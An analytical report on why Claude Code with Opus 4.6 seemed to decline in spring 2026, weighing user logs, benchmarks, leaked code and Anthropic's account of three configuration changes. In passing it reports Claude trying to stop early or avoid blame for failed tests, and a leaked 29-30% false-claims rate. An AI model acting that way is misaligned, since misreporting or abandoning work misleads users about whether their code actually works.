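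Users had some reason to suspect a shortage of computing power. On 26 March, Anthropic made the five-hour limits on Free, Pro and Max plans run out faster on weekday mornings, Pacific time. Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar, who announced the change, said the reason was growing demand and expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before. But usage limits don't make Claude's answers worse, and on 11 April Shihipar denied that Anthropic degrades its models to cope with demand.

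### Weights, settings and instructions

A user who gets a bad answer from Opus 4.6 can't tell which of several things has changed.

One possible change is to the model's weights. If Anthropic had altered them, it would have been selling a different model under the same name, including to companies that use Opus 4.6 through the API.

Another is the settings that a program sends with each request. The most important here is reasoning effort. Before Claude answers, it writes out its reasoning, which Anthropic calls thinking. More thinking usually gives better results, but it takes longer and uses more tokens. If Priya asks for a change to her shop's checkout, Claude might also read the refund code at high effort but skip it at medium effort, even though the weights are the same.

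The last is the text that Claude Code gives the model, including the system prompt and the record of the conversation so far. A bad instruction or a gap in the record can make a good model careless.

### One user's logs

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, made the most detailed complaint in a GitHub issue on 2 April. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), a report that Claude wrote from benvanik's own logs, gives the same figures. Many April articles cited one or the other, but the two are a single piece of evidence, which covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file).

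Claude Code stopped showing the model's thinking during March, so the report estimates the length of each piece of thinking from the length of the coded signature attached to it. In 7,146 cases where both the thinking and its signature were available, their lengths were closely correlated (0.971). The median length of a piece of thinking fell 67%, from about 2,200 characters between 30 January and 8 February to about 720 in late February.

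Claude also read less before editing. It read 6.6 files per edit until 12 February, but only 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%.

On 7 April, a developer named Om Patel wrote on X that someone had measured Claude to have become 67% "dumber". This is presumably the figure for thinking, which describes how long the model reasoned, not how well it did.

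The logs are good evidence that something changed for this user, but it is hard to tell from them what changed. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February, so six of the ten days in the baseline for thinking were before its release. Claude read 21.8 files per edit on the few January days that the logs cover, and 6.3 in the week of the release. If benvanik was using Opus 4.5 in January, part of the decline is a difference between two models that Anthropic had openly released.

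The work also changed. In February, benvanik ran one to three sessions at a time. In March, he ran five to ten or more, across ten projects, and requests to the model rose from 1,498 to 119,341. He typed about the same number of prompts in both months, so each request got far less supervision. The report acknowledges the larger workload but attributes most of the increase to Claude's mistakes and retries, though the logs aren't really enough to separate the two causes.

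The report's most striking number is also its weakest evidence. The report says benvanik's script, which caught Claude trying to stop early or avoid blame for a failed test, was triggered 173 times after 8 March and never before. But benvanik wrote the script in response to those incidents, so it apparently did not exist during the good period. The total is also doubtful, because the report's breakdown by type adds up to 149 and its breakdown by day to 176.

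The report attributed the decline to shorter thinking. It also noted that quality fell just as Anthropic began hiding the thinking from users, although it estimated that the thinking had become shorter before then. Boris Cherny replied on GitHub that hiding the thinking affected only the display, and the report's figures support him. The estimated length of the thinking was about 560 characters in the first five days of March, when nearly all of it was still visible, and about 600 once all of it was hidden.

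The logs give mixed evidence on whether Anthropic rationed thinking at busy times. After 8 March, Claude thought slightly more during working hours on the US west coast than outside them, the opposite of what we would expect from rationing. But it thought less in the early evening than either average, which the report cites as a sign that Anthropic was adjusting the amount of thinking to the load. Another possible explanation is that benvanik gave Claude different work in the evenings.

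### The benchmark reruns

On 12 April, a company called BridgeMind said it had proved the decline. The week before, Opus 4.6 had scored 83.3% and placed second on BridgeBench, the company's test of how often models make things up. In the new run, the model scored 68.3% and placed tenth.

*Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed,’ Critics Call It* (Okoth, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Paul Calcraft, who pointed out that BridgeMind's earlier run had six tasks and its later run had 30. On the six shared tasks, Opus 4.6 fell from 87.6% to 85.4%. Most of that drop came from one invented answer, and BridgeMind had not repeated the runs to see how much the score varied by chance.

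If all the tasks count equally, Opus 4.6 must have averaged about 64% on the 24 new ones. They were harder, in other words, and would probably have lowered the score a week earlier too. (Nobody explains why the first run scored 83.3% in BridgeMind's post and 87.6% in Calcraft's comparison, if it contained only those six tasks.)

MarginLab was already running a better-designed test. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, it gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks every day and looks for statistically significant drops in performance. Because the test uses Claude Code itself, it could in principle catch a bad setting or instruction as well as a change to the model. During the argument over Laurenzo's issue, one user who had noticed a decline in Opus said the tracker showed nothing unusual.

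That is mild evidence against a large drop. If Claude solves about half of the 50 tasks, chance alone moves a day's score by around seven percentage points in either direction, so a small decline would take weeks to show. Benchmark tasks also run without a break, so they would miss one of the faults Anthropic later found, which only appeared after a session had been idle for an hour.

Figures from two security companies also circulated. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline after weeks*, reports that TrustedSec measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code, but doesn't give the number of tasks compared. Veracode's figures are not for Opus 4.6. It found that Opus 4.7 introduced a security hole in 52% of tasks, almost the same rate as the older Opus 4.1 (51%).

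Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) raised the possibility that users had got used to a tool that once amazed them and started noticing its faults. This probably accounts for some complaints, but it can't explain why Claude read fewer files.

### What Anthropic's staff had

The leaked code seemed to offer another kind of proof, because it showed that Anthropic's employees had a better version of Claude Code than its customers did. According to oldeucryptoboi's *The Claude Code Leak*, the public version reported a task as done once Claude had written the code, while the employee version required Claude to run automatic checks first to confirm that the code worked.

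oldeucryptoboi is not a reliable guide to details. The same article gives Buddy a raccoon and a "Queen Ant", neither of which is in the code. But a staff-only instruction of this kind is plausible, and it would matter. If Claude changed Priya's checkout and left out a bracket, an employee's copy would find the error before reporting success, while hers would tell her that the job was finished.

This is a difference between two groups of users on the same day. It could explain a decline only if Anthropic had given customers the extra checks and then removed them, but oldeucryptoboi describes checks that customers never had.

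### The false-claims figure

A comment in the code gave a false-claims rate of 29% to 30%, compared with 16.7% earlier. oldeucryptoboi attributes the higher figure to the "standard model" and says Anthropic kept the fix for its own staff. A customer who read that in April could reasonably have concluded that Opus 4.6 had become almost twice as dishonest and that Anthropic knew it.

The figure is most likely for a different model. In *Anthropic Unintentionally Reveals Claude Code Source Code in Security Breach*, Miller (2026) attributes it to the latest version of Capybara, the codename linked to Mythos, which was not public at the time. Miller confusingly calls Capybara a variant of Claude 4.6, but lists Opus 4.6 separately under the codename Fennec. Neither writer says how Anthropic measured the rate or what it counted as a false claim.

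If Miller is right, one version of an unreleased model did worse than an earlier one, and Anthropic's engineers wrote an instruction to compensate. Giving that instruction only to staff would then make sense, since only staff were using the model.

A coincidence may have added to the confusion. BridgeMind's scores of 83.3% and 68.3% mean error rates of 16.7% and 31.7%, close to the two in the leaked comment. Anyone who saw both sets of numbers within two weeks could easily have thought that one confirmed the other.

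### Anthropic's three causes

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes, which affected Claude Code, Cowork and the kit developers use to build their own agents. According to Anthropic, the API was unaffected.

| Change | Began | Ended | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 |
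| Bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default effort because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In its own tests, medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent and much faster. Anthropic announced the change in a Claude Code dialog, and users could switch back by typing `/effort high`, but most kept the default. Anthropic later called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

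The return to high effort may not have reached everyone on 7 April. The changelog entry for that day, as VentureBeat describes it, covers Team and Enterprise customers and people paying through the API or a cloud provider. It does not mention Pro or Max subscribers.

### Reasoning that disappeared

The bug came from an attempt to save tokens. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning at every turn, so that the model can see why it acted as it did. The prompt cache expired after an hour's break, which made long sessions expensive to resume. Anthropic therefore meant Claude Code to drop the old reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of the bug, Claude Code kept dropping all but the latest piece of reasoning at every turn until the session ended.

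Suppose Priya comes back from a long lunch and asks Claude to simplify the code that handles the shop's discounts. Claude finds a function that looks unused, works out that gift cards depend on it, and leaves it alone. Two requests later, the reasoning about gift cards is gone, so Claude mistakes the function for dead code and deletes it.

Users described this as forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The bug also made requests more expensive, because each deletion changed the conversation and made the cached copy useless. Anthropic thinks this is why some people ran out of usage so quickly. The bug began on 26 March, the same day as the tighter limits for busy hours, so a subscriber could have been affected by both and been unable to tell them apart.

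Anthropic's employees use Claude Code all day, but they missed the bug partly because many of them were using a different build from the public one. An internal experiment also made it hard to reproduce, and a change to how the program displayed thinking hid it in most terminal sessions, even when staff tested public builds. Anthropic has since promised that more of its employees will use the exact build that customers get.

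### The 25-word limit

The third change was a system prompt instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic wrote it for Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy, but also applied it to the older models. Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks and found no problem. Later, one test in a broader set showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

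This length limit works almost in the opposite direction from the staff-only checks that oldeucryptoboi describes. Those checks made Claude do more before it reported success, while the limit left it less room to explain what it had found along the way. Anthropic tested the limit internally for several weeks before 16 April, so employees may already have had it when the code leaked. The staff version of Claude Code had extra checks, but Anthropic also used it to try out changes, including this one, which turned out badly.

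InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) mentions a Reddit user who said the brevity instructions were still there after Anthropic had removed them. But the user quoted the phrase "short and concise", which is not in the instruction Anthropic published. The system prompt may have contained both a strict limit and a milder request to be brief, and Anthropic may have removed only the strict limit.

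InfoQ also reports a complaint that Anthropic's explanation doesn't address. Claude Code hands some tasks to subagents running the cheaper Haiku model, and users see this only if they turn on detailed logging. They may therefore sometimes mistake Haiku's work for Opus 4.6's.

### The drop in February

Benvanik's logs show the largest fall in thinking in late February, before Anthropic had made any of its three changes. The changes also don't fully explain the complaints in April. By the time BridgeMind made its announcement and Geeky Gadgets repeated the complaint, Anthropic had fixed the bug and at least begun restoring high effort, but had not yet added the length limit.

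The April gap is fairly easy to explain. Many users were describing the previous month, some had not installed the update with the fix, and Pro and Max subscribers may still have been on medium effort.

The best candidate for February is adaptive thinking, which Anthropic's post of 23 April doesn't mention. Cherny had told Laurenzo that Opus 4.6 switched to it by default on 9 February, the day after the report's baseline ends. With adaptive thinking, the model decides how much to reason about each task instead of working to a fixed budget (Fortune, 2026). If it thinks briefly about easy steps, its median thinking length will fall even if it thinks as long as before about hard ones. It may also misjudge which steps are easy, and would then edit files without reading them, which is the behavior benvanik's logs show.

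The estimates of thinking, by contrast, barely changed after the switch to medium effort in March. benvanik may have set a different effort level manually, or adaptive thinking may already have caused most of the reduction in thinking.

### Were the weights the same?

The evidence indicates that settings changed, and so did what Claude Code sent the model. Opus 4.6 reasoned less because Anthropic had changed two defaults, and for about two weeks Claude Code deleted some of the model's reasoning. The new instruction was the last of these changes and stayed in place for four days, so it can't have caused the complaints of early April.

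Testing whether the weights changed would require running the same prompts through the API in February and April, with the same settings and enough repeats to rule out chance. None of the April tests did this. The six shared BridgeBench tasks come closest, and they show a difference of about two points.

Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the models were not to blame. He is an independent developer but was relying on Anthropic's account, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in denying that it secretly weakened a paid product. According to Nolan, the company initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely responsible for the problems, which doesn't help its credibility either.

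Still, Anthropic admits to three mistakes, and its account is specific and fits most of what users reported. Anthropic has also admitted to a worse kind of fault before. In August 2025, a faulty update to the software that runs its models made some of Opus 4.1's answers worse for 56.5 hours, as Willison reported at the time. The fault was on Anthropic's servers and required no change to the weights. Anthropic says it checked for a similar problem in 2026 and found none, but outsiders can't confirm this.

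The suspicion about computing power is harder to dismiss, because it is compatible with Anthropic's explanation. Less thinking takes less computing power, and the company told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. Anthropic may have chosen medium effort partly for that reason, although it mentions only delays and users' limits. There is no evidence that it moved capacity from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. The only documented harm the new model did to the old one was the length limit, which Anthropic added two days after Geeky Gadgets reported the decline.
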